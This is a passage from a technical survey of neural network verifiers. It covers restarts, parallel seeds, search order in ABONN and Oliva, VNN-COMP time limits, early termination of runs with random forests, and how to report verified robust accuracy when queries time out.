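The small gains could be partly chance, since each solver had one run per problem. But forgetting the clauses reduced the number of unsatisfiable problems solved in all six comparisons. This supports Duong and colleagues on proofs, which made up all 111 queries in the NeuralSAT and VeriStable tests. It gives no reason to expect the same for counterexamples, where a fresh start often helped even when the solver lost its clauses. An attack on a network already restarts this way when it tries again from a new random starting point.

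The success of NeuralSAT's restarts is also poor evidence that its running times are heavy-tailed. Li, Fleming and colleagues note that researchers no longer accept that heavy tails explain why restarts help clause-learning solvers. One alternative explanation is that restarts lead the solver to learn better clauses. Zhang and colleagues still describe the spread they found as heavy-tailed, but they measured ratios between runs and did not fit a distribution to the tail.

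### Restarts in current verifiers

*NeuralSAT*, a 2025 paper by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, describes an updated version of the tool that still restarts and keeps its learned clauses, and lets users set the number of restarts. The tool's project page gives the same two restart triggers as VeriStable, so the 50-second rule seems to be gone. On the 2024 competition benchmarks, the updated version proved 1,296 properties and refuted 981, almost the same as α,β-CROWN's 1,298 and 982. The paper does not report how the tool performs without restarts.

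The descriptions of the other leading verifiers in the 2025 competition report do not mention restarts. α,β-CROWN instead tries to shrink a single search. Among its methods, Kaulen and colleagues list cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds) and a newer technique that removes the parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample. The newer technique cut the total running time by more than half on some controller-stability queries. One of the cutting-plane methods, BICCOS, derives its constraints from subproblems that the search has already closed. These constraints serve much the same purpose as learned clauses, so α,β-CROWN would now have information to keep if it restarted.

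No new restart experiment on neural network verifiers seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The missing comparison, which would be simple to run, is between NeuralSAT without restarts, with restarts that keep the clauses, and with restarts that drop them. It would take at most 90 hours of computing per seed on the 60 CIFAR-10 queries. It should also include queries with hard-to-find counterexamples, which neither published test had.

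## Running several searches and changing the search order

A restarting verifier tries one search after another. With several processors, it can run the searches at the same time and stop when the first one finishes, so nobody has to choose a cutoff.

### Parallel runs of one query

Suppose k runs of the same query start together with different seeds. If they are independent, the query is still unsolved after t seconds only if every run is unfinished, so

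P(min > t) = P(T > t)^k,

where min is the shortest of the k running times. For the power law P(T > t) = t^(−α), this equals t^(−kα). Running k copies therefore multiplies the tail index by k. The mean is kα/(kα − 1) seconds if kα exceeds 1, and infinite otherwise. The table uses α = 1/2, and its last column multiplies the wall-clock time by the number of runs.

| Runs | Tail index | Unfinished after 100 s | Mean wall-clock time | Mean total computing |
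|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | infinite | infinite |
| 2 | 1 | 1% | infinite | infinite |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1% | 3 s | 9 s |
| 4 | 2 | 0.01% | 2 s | 8 s |
| 10 | 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.25 s | 12.5 s |

A single processor that restarts at the best cutoff takes 5.8 seconds on average for this query. Three parallel runs without restarts finish sooner but use more computing time in total. Restarting all three runs together every 3.4 seconds is faster still, with a mean of 2.3 seconds of wall-clock time, or 6.8 seconds of total computing time.

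Parallel runs are better when processors would otherwise sit idle or when nobody knows a sensible cutoff. Restarting is better when the tail is very heavy. The register allocation problem described earlier had a tail index of 0.10, so it would take more than ten parallel runs to make the mean runtime finite, whereas restarting can do this on one processor.

On other queries, the extra processors help less. If running times are exponential, the first of k parallel runs finishes k times as fast on average, and the total computing stays the same. If running times are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, three runs halve the mean time but use 50% more computing. If the query always takes 100 seconds, three runs still take 100 seconds, and two of the processors are wasted. On a benchmark with many queries, those processors could work on other queries instead, so parallel copies shorten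 the whole benchmark only if they reduce the total computing.

The runs must also differ, because copies of a deterministic verifier all build the same search tree. Copies that share one GPU slow each other down as well. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), each worker in Marabou's portfolio mode solves the same query with a different seed, which affects a randomized part of the search called DeepSoI.

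### What seeds do to mixed integer programming solvers

Mixed integer programming solvers also use branch and bound, and researchers have measured their variation across seeds far more thoroughly than that of neural network verifiers. Lodi and Tramontani (2013), in *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming*, trace much of this variation to ties. The solver scores the variables it could branch on and, when several tie, takes whichever comes first. Listing the variables in another order changes that choice and the rest of the search. Rounding can also create or break ties, so the search can differ between machines. CPLEX solved one sports scheduling problem without branching on Linux, but the same version needed 1,426 subproblems on AIX.

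In one test they report, the solver SCIP ran 100 times on each of 67 problems, with the rows and columns shuffled each time. The slowest run took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest, depending on the problem. For comparison, 100 running times drawn from the t^(−1/2) power law would typically span a factor of about 20,000. FICO (2018), which makes the solver Xpress, found that ten shuffles changed the running time by more than a factor of 2 on 118 of 240 problems and by more than a factor of 10 on 30. In the most extreme case, one run took 0.02 seconds and another timed out.

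Despite that much variation, taking the fastest of five non-default seeds on 87 standard problems reduced the average time only from 43.7 seconds with the default seed to 30.1 seconds for Gurobi, and from 50.6 to 29.9 seconds for CPLEX. Running all five seeds in parallel until the first one finishes would therefore use about three times as much computing as a single default run. These averages are geometric means, which give little weight to a few very slow runs, so they reflect typical problems more than the tail.

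The benefit near the time limit is also modest. Lodi and Tramontani ran CPLEX with two seeds on more than 3,000 problems, with a 10,000-second limit. CPLEX solved 3,051 of them with at least one of the seeds. It failed to solve 17 of these with one seed and 35 with the other, so running both would have raised the number solved by about 1% with twice the computation.

It takes less computation to make several short runs and continue only one. Lodi and Tramontani describe a method that does this, bet-and-run, by Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci. It starts the solver from several equally good solutions of the first linear programming problem, explores just five subproblems from each, and uses eight indicators to choose which search to finish. The method can work only if these early indicators predict which search will be short. The first trials were promising.

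Some neural network verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and VeriStable, are subject to the same variation when they call such solvers. Their running times could change with the solver's seed or version even if the verifier always splits on the same neurons, so a benchmark log should include the seed and version. Gurobi warns that changing the seed alone can change performance, and recommends running the same model many times with different seeds. All these measurements come from general optimization problems, so the spread on verification queries could be larger or smaller.

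### Dividing the query among processors

A verifier can give each processor a different part of the query instead of the whole query. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes how Marabou does this with split-and-conquer. Marabou divides the query into N₀ subqueries and gives each a time limit T₀. If a subquery times out, Marabou splits it into N smaller ones, each with a time limit F times as long. The search ends if any subquery yields a counterexample. Marabou has proved the property once it shows that none of the remaining subqueries has a counterexample.

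Suppose Marabou starts with four subqueries and a limit of 10 seconds, with N = 2 and F = 1.5. Three subqueries finish in 2, 3 and 5 seconds, but the fourth times out. Marabou splits it in two, with a limit of 15 seconds each, and the halves take 6 and 12 seconds. With four processors, the proof takes 22 seconds. The total computing time is 38 seconds, including the 10 seconds wasted on the subquery that timed out.

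Wu and colleagues prove that when the property holds, fewer than 1/N of the calls time out. Each timeout creates N new calls, so starting from N₀ calls, m timeouts lead to N₀ + Nm calls in all, and m is less than 1/N of that total. The bound doesn't limit the fraction of time wasted, because a call that times out uses its full time limit, while a successful one may take a fraction of a second.

Splitting the query once, without time limits, would not remove a heavy tail. A proof requires every piece to finish, so its wall-clock time is that of the slowest piece. If k independent pieces each have a tail t^(−α), the chance that the slowest takes longer than t is about k·t^(−α) for large t, so the tail index is still α. Splitting the slow pieces again is therefore important to the method. It works like a restart on a smaller problem, and the growing time limit lets hard pieces finish.

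The pieces should also be about equally hard. Wu and colleagues give the example of one split into subqueries that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another into subqueries that take 150 and 160. Both splits total 310 seconds of work, but on two processors the first finishes in 300 seconds and the second in 160. They also found many splits that left one or both halves about as hard as the original.

Marabou can find balanced splits using a neuron's polarity, (a + b)/(b − a), where a and b are the lower and upper bounds on its input. A value near 0 means the range is roughly symmetric around zero. In the small network worked by hand, x₃ has a polarity of 2/3 and x₄ has a polarity of −1/3, so x₄ is the better choice under this rule. Splitting on x₄ also led to the shorter proof.

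Marabou still used split-and-conquer in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). By default, it now divides the input region for networks with at most ten inputs and splits on neurons for networks with more inputs.

### Keeping unresolved subproblems

When a split-and-conquer call times out, Marabou keeps the subquery but discards the search done within it. A verifier could instead save the subproblems that are still open and continue from them later. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, do something similar across a series of related queries. Their program, FaVeX, looks for the pixels that matter to a classification. It uses a verifier to check whether the label stays the same when certain pixels vary, then adds another pixel and checks again.

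Consecutive queries are so similar that the verifier often makes the same splits. FaVeX therefore saves the subproblems at the leaves of the search tree and starts the next query from them. The verifier must recompute their bounds because the new query allows more inputs, but it doesn't have to repeat the splits that led to them.

The published algorithm also saves unresolved subproblems when a query times out. In practice, FaVeX discards them when adding pixels one at a time, because De Palma and colleagues expect that starting from them would cause further timeouts. When testing whole groups of pixels, it goes back to the subproblems from the query before the timeout. It also discards subproblems when there are too many.

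On networks with 100 hidden neurons, reuse cut the average time per explanation from 477 to 275 seconds for traffic signs and from 198 to 111 seconds for CIFAR-10. On two larger kinds of network, with about 25,000 and 230,000 neurons, it changed the time by less than 2%. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons, a split that helped on one query is unlikely to help on the next.

That explanation would not apply when someone raises the time limit and reruns the same query. The old splits would still be valid, and the verifier would not have to revisit the subproblems it had already closed. If the open subproblems fit in storage, a run stopped at 600 seconds could continue to 1,200 seconds with only 600 more seconds of computation. FaVeX does not test resuming a run this way.

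### Two verifiers that change the order

A verifier can also keep its splits as they are and change which open subproblem it examines next. Two verifiers from 2025 do this. One is Oliva, whose repeated runs served earlier as evidence about seeds. The other is ABONN, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced. Both give each undecided subproblem a score for how likely it seems to contain a counterexample:

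λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · p̂/p̂_min.

Here depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of neurons in the network, p̂ is the subproblem's negative bound, and p̂_min is the value used to scale it. A more negative bound raises the score. Both verifiers set λ to 1/2. In a network with 6,756 neurons, ten more splits add only 0.0007 to the score, while the bound can add up to 0.5, so the bound determines the result of almost every comparison.

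Always following the highest score could trap the search in a part of the tree that only looks promising. ABONN avoids this with Monte Carlo tree search, which also explores neglected branches. At each split, it adds a bonus of 0.2·√(2 ln n / m) to a branch's score, where n is the number of subproblems explored below the split and m is the number in that branch. If ABONN has explored 80 subproblems on one side and 20 on the other, the bonuses are about 0.07 and 0.14. It then picks the less explored side unless the other side's score is at least 0.07 higher.

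The randomized version of Oliva uses simulated annealing, which makes many random choices early on and fewer later. If two branches' scores differ by g, it picks a branch at random with probability e^(−g/T) and otherwise uses the scores. The "temperature" T starts at 1 and falls by 1% at each step. For a difference of 0.1, it picks at random 90% of the time at the start but only 13% after 300 steps.

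The table compares ABONN and the deterministic version of Oliva with a baseline that uses the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons but examines subproblems in the order they arise. The time limit was 1,000 seconds.

| Verifier and images | Queries | Baseline solved | New order solved | Largest speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABONN, MNIST | 216 | 154 | 149 | 15.2× |
| ABONN, CIFAR-10 | 336 | 76 | 248 | 24.7× |
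| Oliva, MNIST | 178 | 161 | 162 | 22× |
| Oliva, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 115 | 377 | 81× |

For queries with a counterexample, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* reports that Oliva was typically about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline on one CIFAR-10 network and 3 times as fast on another. For proofs, it took about as long as the baseline. These figures cover only queries that both programs solved. The largest speedups come from queries on which the baseline ran for about 1,000 seconds, so it probably timed out on them instead of solving them.

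Fukuda and colleagues show the same separation for ABONN on two networks, but they don't give typical speedups. On a small MNIST network, ABONN's times were less spread out than the baseline's when a counterexample existed, and almost the same as the baseline's for proofs. On the deepest CIFAR-10 network, ABONN quickly found counterexamples for many queries on which the baseline timed out. Fukuda and colleagues were surprised that ABONN was also faster on proofs for this network.

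Part of such gains can come from how researchers choose the queries. Lodi and Tramontani describe a test on 38 problems that had been hard for CPLEX. Adding a constraint that ruled nothing out and only reordered the variables made CPLEX faster in eight of nine trials, by up to 25%. The Oliva experiments excluded queries that the baseline could settle without a split, which favors the new order in a similar way. But this filter is mild, and the effect is probably too small to explain the hundreds of extra queries solved.

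Oliva also solved more queries than α,β-CROWN (539 to 307). However, the experiments ran on an eight-core machine with no GPU listed, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from processing subproblems on a GPU.

A further test compared the randomized Oliva with ABONN on 34 queries that have counterexamples. On several of the slow queries, repeated runs of Oliva found a counterexample and ABONN did not. On one of these, ABONN found nothing even when it ran past the 1,000-second limit. Parallel seeds should help on queries like these, although the seed made little difference to Oliva's time on most others.

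### Why a new order does not shorten a proof

Suppose the search tree has ten full levels of splits, and the verifier can find a counterexample in only one of the 1,024 subproblems at the bottom. If it works level by level, it examines the 1,023 subproblems above the bottom level and then, on average, half of those at the bottom, or about 1,500 in total. If the scores direct it to the correct branch at every split, it examines at most 21 (the original query plus two subproblems at each of the ten levels).

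If there is no counterexample, the verifier has to examine all 2,047 subproblems, whatever the search order. Whether a subproblem closes depends on its bound, which is determined by the neurons the verifier has fixed, not by when it computes the bound. Every order therefore produces the same tree, as long as the rule for choosing the next neuron uses only information from the current subproblem. Parallel runs that differ only in search order don't speed up a proof, but split-and-conquer can still divide the work.

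The search order can matter if the verifier learns during the search. Learned clauses can close a subproblem early, and Marabou's pseudo-impact rule chooses neurons according to how much past splits helped. In ABONN, the choice of neuron depends only on the current subproblem, so changing the order should not change it, although Fukuda and colleagues suggest that ABONN's order led to better choices on the deep CIFAR-10 network. Oliva used the same rule for choosing neurons and gained nothing on proofs. The baseline solved only 23 of the 120 queries on the deep CIFAR-10 network, so the comparison of proofs there involves few cases and may reflect chance.

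Even with a fixed tree, the search order affects how much memory a proof needs. After twenty full levels of splits, a verifier that works level by level must store about a million open subproblems. A verifier that finishes each branch before starting the next never has more than 21 open, so it could complete a proof on which the other runs out of memory.

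## Setting a time limit and stopping runs early

Some runs will time out whatever order a verifier searches in, so the time limit affects every result from a benchmark. The annual competition usually sets the limit by dividing a fixed total time by the number of queries.

### Limits in the competition

A benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each query. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 rules cap the total of these limits at six hours per benchmark. The organisers also adjust the limits for each verifier's measured start-up overhead. This adjustment matters most when the limit is short. For example, α,β-CROWN's overhead of 5.6 seconds in 2026 would use up 28% of a 20-second limit but less than 0.5% of a 20-minute one.

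The limits for two benchmarks show how the budget works:

safeNLP: 1,080 queries × 20 seconds = 21,600 seconds = 6 hours

ViT: 200 queries × 100 seconds = 20,000 seconds = 5.6 hours

The safeNLP benchmark has 1,080 queries, picked at random to fit the time available. The 116-second limit for ACAS Xu was also chosen to fit the time available, since 186 queries at 116 seconds each add up to just under six hours. Neither limit depends on how the running times are distributed.

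The six-hour rule also applied in the competition before 2025's (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) and in the 2026 competition (Ladner and colleagues). But two of the 24 main-track benchmarks in 2026 exceeded the cap, at 15.0 and 11.5 hours, and the competition report does not explain why. Sixteen others used between 5.3 and 6.0 hours. The table shows some of the resulting time limits, averaged over each benchmark's queries.

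| Benchmark, 2026 | Queries | Sum of limits | Average limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 6.0 h | 20 s | 100% |
| CORA | 180 | 1.5 h | 30 s | 84% |
| ViT | 200 | 5.6 h | 100 s | 62% |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 6.0 h | 116 s | 100% |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 6.0 h | 360 s | 63% |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 6.0 h | 480 s | 80% |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 15.0 h | 900 s | 100% |
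| VGGNet-16 | 18 | 6.0 h | 1,200 s | 100% |

The two longest limits in the table belong to benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solved completely. In one of them, LinearizeNN, nine verifiers solved all 60 queries. α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the ViT queries unsolved, yet ViT has a much shorter limit.

With a fixed time budget, longer limits mean fewer queries. The ViT designers could have used 20 queries at 1,000 seconds instead of 200 at 100 seconds. But with 20 queries, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 11 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for 200. The cap is also stricter than it needs to be, because it counts each query's full time limit even if the query is solved sooner.

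A few designers chose their limits differently. The CORA team set a short limit to encourage fast verification. For a benchmark of two-level lattice networks, the designers set the limit first, and it determined how many networks would fit into six hours. Relusplitter, which rewrites existing networks into equivalent but harder ones, comes closest to basing its limits on running times. Its designers shortened the limits for the original queries after looking at earlier results, then gave the rewritten queries three times as long.

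### What a longer limit costs

A better way to choose a limit is to compare the extra queries solved with the extra computing time. Let S(t) = P(T > t) be the share of a benchmark's n queries still unfinished after t seconds, and let f(t) be the rate at which that share falls. Raising the limit from L by a small amount dL keeps n·S(L) runs going for dL seconds longer, and n·f(L)·dL of them finish. The number of extra queries solved per extra second of computing is therefore

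h(L) = f(L)/S(L),

which statisticians call the hazard rate. Here it describes the spread across queries, with one run each.

For an exponential distribution, the hazard rate is constant, so the tenth hour of computing solves as many queries as the first, as long as some remain. For a power law with tail index α, it is α/L, which falls as the limit rises. If one more solved query is worth H hours of computing, the best limit is then

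L = αH.

With α = 1/2 and H = 1 hour, the limit should be 30 minutes. On the Marabou benchmark, the power law through the two known points had an index of 0.012, which gives a limit of about 43 seconds. That curve is a poor model of the benchmark, but the calculation shows that a long limit gains little when the survival curve is nearly flat.

If runtimes follow a power law with tail exponent α, each doubling of the time limit solves the same share of the remaining queries, 1 − 2^(−α). This share is 29% for α = 1/2 and 0.8% for α = 0.012.

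### A pilot run

In practice, one can estimate these quantities from a sample of queries:

1. Draw 50 to 100 queries at random and run them with a limit several times longer than the one you expect to use.
2. For each doubling of the time, such as 10 to 20 seconds and 20 to 40 seconds, count the queries solved and the hours of computing used.
3. Decide in advance how many hours one more solved query is worth, and set the limit at the end of the last doubling that met this price.
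4. Run the whole benchmark with this limit, then check the results at half and double the limit.

The last doublings usually contain few solved queries, so the estimates are rough. If 30 runs are unfinished and none finishes during the next doubling, the true share that would finish could be as high as about 10%. A single empty doubling can also be misleading if the verifier has a fixed schedule. On the first 45 ACAS Xu queries in 2026, NeuralSAT returned no proofs in the first 11 seconds, then proved 44 within the next three seconds. A pilot should run well past any such stage, and waiting for two poor doublings in a row is safer.

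The Challenging Certified Training benchmark began with something like a very large pilot. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 runs timed out, which amounts to about 832 hours of computing. Doubling the limit could have added up to another 832 hours and solved anywhere from none to all of the remaining queries.

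Kaulen then chose 60 queries for the competition by how long they had taken: 24 had finished within 100 seconds, 18 had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and 18 had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original queries. A pilot on these 60 would help set the competition's time limit, but using it to set a limit for the full set would require weighting each group by its share of the original queries.

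α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 in the competition, with an average limit of 360 seconds, compared with 42 in the original runs. Cutting the limit by almost two thirds seems to have cost few queries. The hardware and settings may have differed, though, and some of the 38 may have been among the original timeouts.

Kaulen and colleagues report how many queries were solved after the first ten seconds, which is enough for a rough version of the third step. The hours below are estimates because the published totals also include the first ten seconds of each run.

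| Verifier and benchmark | Solved within 10 s | Solved from 10 to 600 s | Hours after 10 s | Extra queries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet, Conv Big | 798 | 70 | about 10 | about 7 |
| Oval, Conv Big | 823 | 19 | about 15 | 1.3 |
| α,β-CROWN, Conv Big | 917 | 1 | about 1.4 | 0.7 |
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou | about 180 | 11 to 15 | about 51 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

If solving an extra query justifies one hour of running time, the long limit is worthwhile for VeriNet and Oval on Conv Big but not for α,β-CROWN on Marabou, where each extra query took between three and five hours. These are averages over the whole interval. Most of the late answers may have come soon after ten seconds, in which case an intermediate limit would have taken much less time per extra query.

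### Checking half and double the limit

The log already contains the results at half the limit. To get results at double the limit, only the unsolved queries need more time. If u queries are unsolved at limit L, continuing them takes at most u·L more seconds, while restarting them takes up to 2u·L.

The single-query times in the 2026 competition report show how different the answer can be for different verifiers. On the first 45 ACAS Xu queries, halving the 116-second limit to 58 seconds would cost α,β-CROWN nothing, since it needs about two seconds for each. nnenum would lose two queries. SobolBox, which samples inputs and optimises from the most promising ones, would lose all 45, because it took between 64 and 70 seconds on every one of them. (Its verdicts that a property holds are not proofs.)

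Running times follow yet another pattern on fifteen consecutive queries about networks used in computer systems. They rise steadily for three verifiers, including PyRAT, a tool from the French research organisation CEA. The table shows how many of these queries each verifier would solve at four time limits.

| Limit | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 s | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 s | 15 | 8 | 2 |
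| 100 s | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| 200 s | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Raising the limit from 100 to 200 seconds would let PyRAT solve six more queries with three minutes of extra computing in total. With a 100-second limit, those six would look just like the unsolved queries in the Marabou benchmark, so the check at double the limit is worth the extra computing time.

A verifier that divides its time in proportion to the limit needs a new run for each limit, because cutting off a logged run early may not reproduce a run with a shorter limit. For the two small MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN could spend 240 seconds, or 40% of its 600-second limit, on mixed integer programming. With a 300-second limit, it would move on to branch and bound after 120 seconds and have 180 seconds left, whereas a logged run cut off at 300 seconds would have only 60 seconds of branch and bound.

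### Predicting which runs will time out

A single time limit stops every unfinished run at the same point, although some may be close to an answer. Kaulen and colleagues keep a 600-second limit but stop a run earlier if a model predicts with high confidence that the run will time out. They apply the model to each run every ten seconds.

Some of its inputs describe the query and stay fixed during the run. They include the correct class's margin over the runner-up on the original image, the margin that remains after the attack, the bounds from the fast incomplete methods, and the number of unstable neurons. For VeriNet, they also include the share of output conditions settled by the first linear programming call.

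Other inputs track the progress of the search:

- the number of subproblems created and the number bounded so far
- the share of subproblems already closed
- the current bounds for the whole query
- the depth of the search tree
- for verifiers that use GPU batches, the number completed, and the time the last one took

The model is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each make a prediction from a series of simple tests, such as whether the search has created more than 5,000 subproblems. Each ten-second checkpoint has its own forest of 200 trees, because the same number of subproblems means something different after 10 seconds than after 300. Each forest is trained on earlier runs, using their features at that checkpoint and whether they were solved within 600 seconds. The training data also include runs that finished before the checkpoint, with their final features, so that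 the forest has examples of completed searches.

The forest gives each run a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to time out. If the score exceeds 0.99, the verifier stops and returns "unknown". With 200 trees casting one vote each, at least 199 must predict a timeout. A run that scores 0.97 after ten seconds continues, but if it scores 0.995 at the next checkpoint, it ends at 20 seconds.

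Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on 27 combinations of verifier and benchmark. They split each set of queries into five parts and tested the forests on each part after training them on the other four.

### Savings and lost queries

On average, early termination cut the running time by 64%. Among runs that lasted longer than ten seconds, it stopped 84% of those that would have timed out and wrongly stopped 5% of the solvable queries. The table shows some of the best and worst results.

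| Verifier and benchmark | Hours without | Hours with | Solved without | Solved with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ViT | 41.86 | 1.94 | 251 | 251 |
| α,β-CROWN, Marabou | 51.73 | 2.47 | 193 | 192 |
| Oval, 8x100 | 94.69 | 3.57 | 387 | 386 |
| α,β-CROWN, 5x100 | 31.44 | 21.97 | 868 | 868 |
| VeriNet, Marabou | 54.28 | 6.36 | 176 | 168 |
| α,β-CROWN, Conv Small | 1.26 | 1.00 | 979 | 969 |
| Oval, Conv Small | 6.06 | 6.08 | 958 | 958 |

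The 64% saving gives each combination equal weight. The saving in total hours is larger, at 77% (from 1,072 to 242), because the method works best where timeouts take up most of the time. Across all combinations, it lost 41 of 13,348 solved queries, or 0.3%.

The saving on ViT averages about 577 seconds per unsolved query across 249 queries, so these runs stopped after an average of 23 seconds. About 2% of them still ran to the limit, so most of the others must have stopped at the first or second checkpoint. On 5x100, the same calculation gives an average stopping time of about 230 seconds. This is close to when α,β-CROWN finishes its mixed integer programming and begins to branch, so the forests may have had too little information before then.

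The two largest losses, of ten and eight queries, occurred because the forests had too few examples of one outcome to learn from. α,β-CROWN left only one Conv Small query unsolved, so the forests had almost no examples of a timeout, and they lost ten queries to save 16 minutes. On Marabou, VeriNet solved very few queries after the first ten seconds, and the forests wrongly stopped more than half of those. A benchmark with hardly any timeouts also has little to gain from stopping runs early.

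A lower confidence threshold saves more time but loses more queries. These are the totals for α,β-CROWN over all eleven benchmarks:

| Confidence threshold | Hours | Solved | Extra queries per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35 | 5,625 | |
| 0.9 | 49 | 5,744 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 71 | 5,768 | 1.1 |
| No early termination | 326 | 5,785 | 0.07 |

The last column compares each row with the one above it. Running every query to the limit instead of using the 0.99 threshold solves 17 more queries and takes 254 more hours, or about 15 hours for each additional query solved. The threshold can therefore be chosen the same way as the time limit, by deciding how many hours one more solved query is worth. If it is worth one hour, a threshold of 0.99 is about right.

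### What the experiment leaves out

Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on recorded runs of up to 600 seconds per query, calculating when the forests would have stopped each run. The simulation should be fairly accurate, since stopping a run does not change what happened before. Computing the forests' predictions takes very little time, and training a forest took 0.16 seconds on average. Collecting the training runs takes longer, because they have to go to the full limit.

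For ViT, training on 400 of the 500 queries would take about 33.5 hours, and the other 100 would then take about 24 minutes. The total would be 33.9 hours instead of 41.9, a saving of only 19%. With 10,000 similar queries, the total would be about 71 hours instead of 837, a saving of 92%, so the method is most useful for large sets of queries about the same network. The long runs from a pilot can also serve as training data.

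The experiment trained a separate forest for each verifier and benchmark, and tested it only on queries from the same benchmark. It therefore gives no evidence that a forest would work on a different network, perturbation radius or machine. Some features, such as GPU batch time, depend directly on the hardware. A longer time limit would also require new training runs, because the old runs do not show which queries would finish after 600 seconds.

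The study does not compare the forests with a shorter fixed limit, but its figures allow a partial comparison. On Conv Big, α,β-CROWN would solve 917 queries in at most 0.17 hours with a ten-second limit. It solved 918 in 1.01 hours with the forests at the 0.99 threshold, so they were hardly worth using. On Marabou, about 180 queries would be solved in roughly an hour with a ten-second limit. Early termination solved 188 in 1.07 hours with the 0.5 threshold and 192 in 2.47 hours with the 0.99 threshold, so the forests did identify runs worth continuing.

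Anyone using the method in a benchmark should record early termination as a separate reason for stopping. The Kaplan–Meier estimator also does not suit these runs, because the forests stop the runs that seem to have the longest left. Benchmark users can check for errors by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue to the limit. The share that finish would estimate how many solvable queries the forests stop and so leave counted as unsolved in the verified accuracy.

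### How predictable is the tail?

These results show that one can often predict from the state of a search whether it will finish within ten minutes. Part of this prediction is easy, because most runs that last beyond ten seconds on the hard benchmarks time out. For α,β-CROWN on Marabou, at least 95% did, so always predicting a timeout would be right at least that often. The forests did better, identifying 99% of the timeouts while wrongly predicting a timeout for only one of the 11 to 15 queries that α,β-CROWN solved later.

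Predicting the actual running time was much harder. Kaulen and colleagues trained another set of forests for this, using the features at ten seconds. For α,β-CROWN, the predictions explained 88% of the variance on 5x100, but on Marabou they were worse than always guessing the average. Kaulen and colleagues concluded that the predictions did not generalise well enough to be useful. Even an accurate model of this kind would give no information about the tail beyond 600 seconds, since the training data do not distinguish a query that needs 601 seconds from one that needs a year.

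For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features overall were the number of subproblems and the current lower bound. The number of unstable neurons limits the depth of the tree, but it mattered little, probably because no search came near that limit in ten minutes. These results fit the earlier example of a bound that rises only half as much with each split, where the slow progress is visible long before the time runs out.

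But a run with a bad split near the top of the tree would also have many open subproblems and little progress. The forests could correctly predict that a run will be slow whether the query is hard or the run was unlucky, and one run per query is not enough to tell which. One could test this by partly randomising the splits and rerunning the flagged queries with several new seeds. If many of them finished quickly, a verifier should restart the search when the forest flags a run, instead of giving up.

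## Reporting verified accuracy when queries time out

A query goes unsolved when its run reaches the time limit or a forest stops it early. Anyone who reports the network's accuracy has to decide how to count these queries, and that choice can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### An interval instead of one figure

Suppose a verifier checks N test inputs, proves V of them robust, refutes R and leaves U unsolved. A misclassified picture counts as refuted, because the unchanged picture is already a counterexample. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls the share of inputs that really are robust the true robust accuracy. It includes every proved input and no refuted one, while anything from none to all of the unsolved inputs may belong to it. Therefore

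V/N ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (V + U)/N,

and the width of the interval is U/N.

Take 1,000 test inputs, of which the verifier proves 500, refutes 300 and leaves 200 unsolved. There are three common ways to turn these counts into one number:

| Unsolved inputs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 500/1,000 | 50% |
| Drop | 500/800 | 62.5% |
| Count as robust | 700/1,000 | 70% |

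Only the 50% figure is a guarantee of robustness. If the verifier's proofs are correct, at least half of the inputs are robust, however the unsolved queries would have ended. The 70% figure is an upper bound. The 62.5% figure is an estimate that is correct only if 125 of the 200 unsolved inputs are robust, the same proportion as among the solved ones.

There is little reason to expect that proportion, because the unsolved inputs are not a random sample. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, searched for the largest safe radius of each picture and found that timeouts cluster around it. So at a fixed radius, most of the unsolved pictures are borderline cases. Proving robustness also tends to take longer than finding a counterexample, so a short time limit can leave many more robust inputs unsolved than fragile ones.

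NeuralSAT's results on CIFAR-100 show how badly dropping unresolved queries can distort verified accuracy. With the full time limit, it found 87 proofs and 25 counterexamples for 200 queries, so dropping the rest gives 78%. With a ten-second limit, it would have found at most 4 proofs and at least 23 counterexamples, and dropping the rest would give 15% or less. The shorter limit widens the interval from 43.5–87.5% to roughly 2–89%, which still contains the first one. More time can only narrow the interval, because new proofs raise the lower end and new counterexamples reduce the upper end, whereas the figure from dropping can move either way.

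An attack alone gives an upper end. *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes that if attacks succeed on a share E of the inputs, at most 1 − E can be robust. So when a paper gives both verified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same images and radius, the reader has an interval. If the network in the example had misclassified 100 images and an attack had changed the label of another 180, the upper end would be 72%, and the search would then have lowered it to 70% by refuting 20 more.

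The guaranteed figure also depends on the denominator. Bosman and colleagues note that some researchers leave out the pictures that the network misclassifies. In the example, that would raise the figure from 50% to 500/900, or 55.6%, for the same network.

### Sampling error and a cheaper way to narrow the interval

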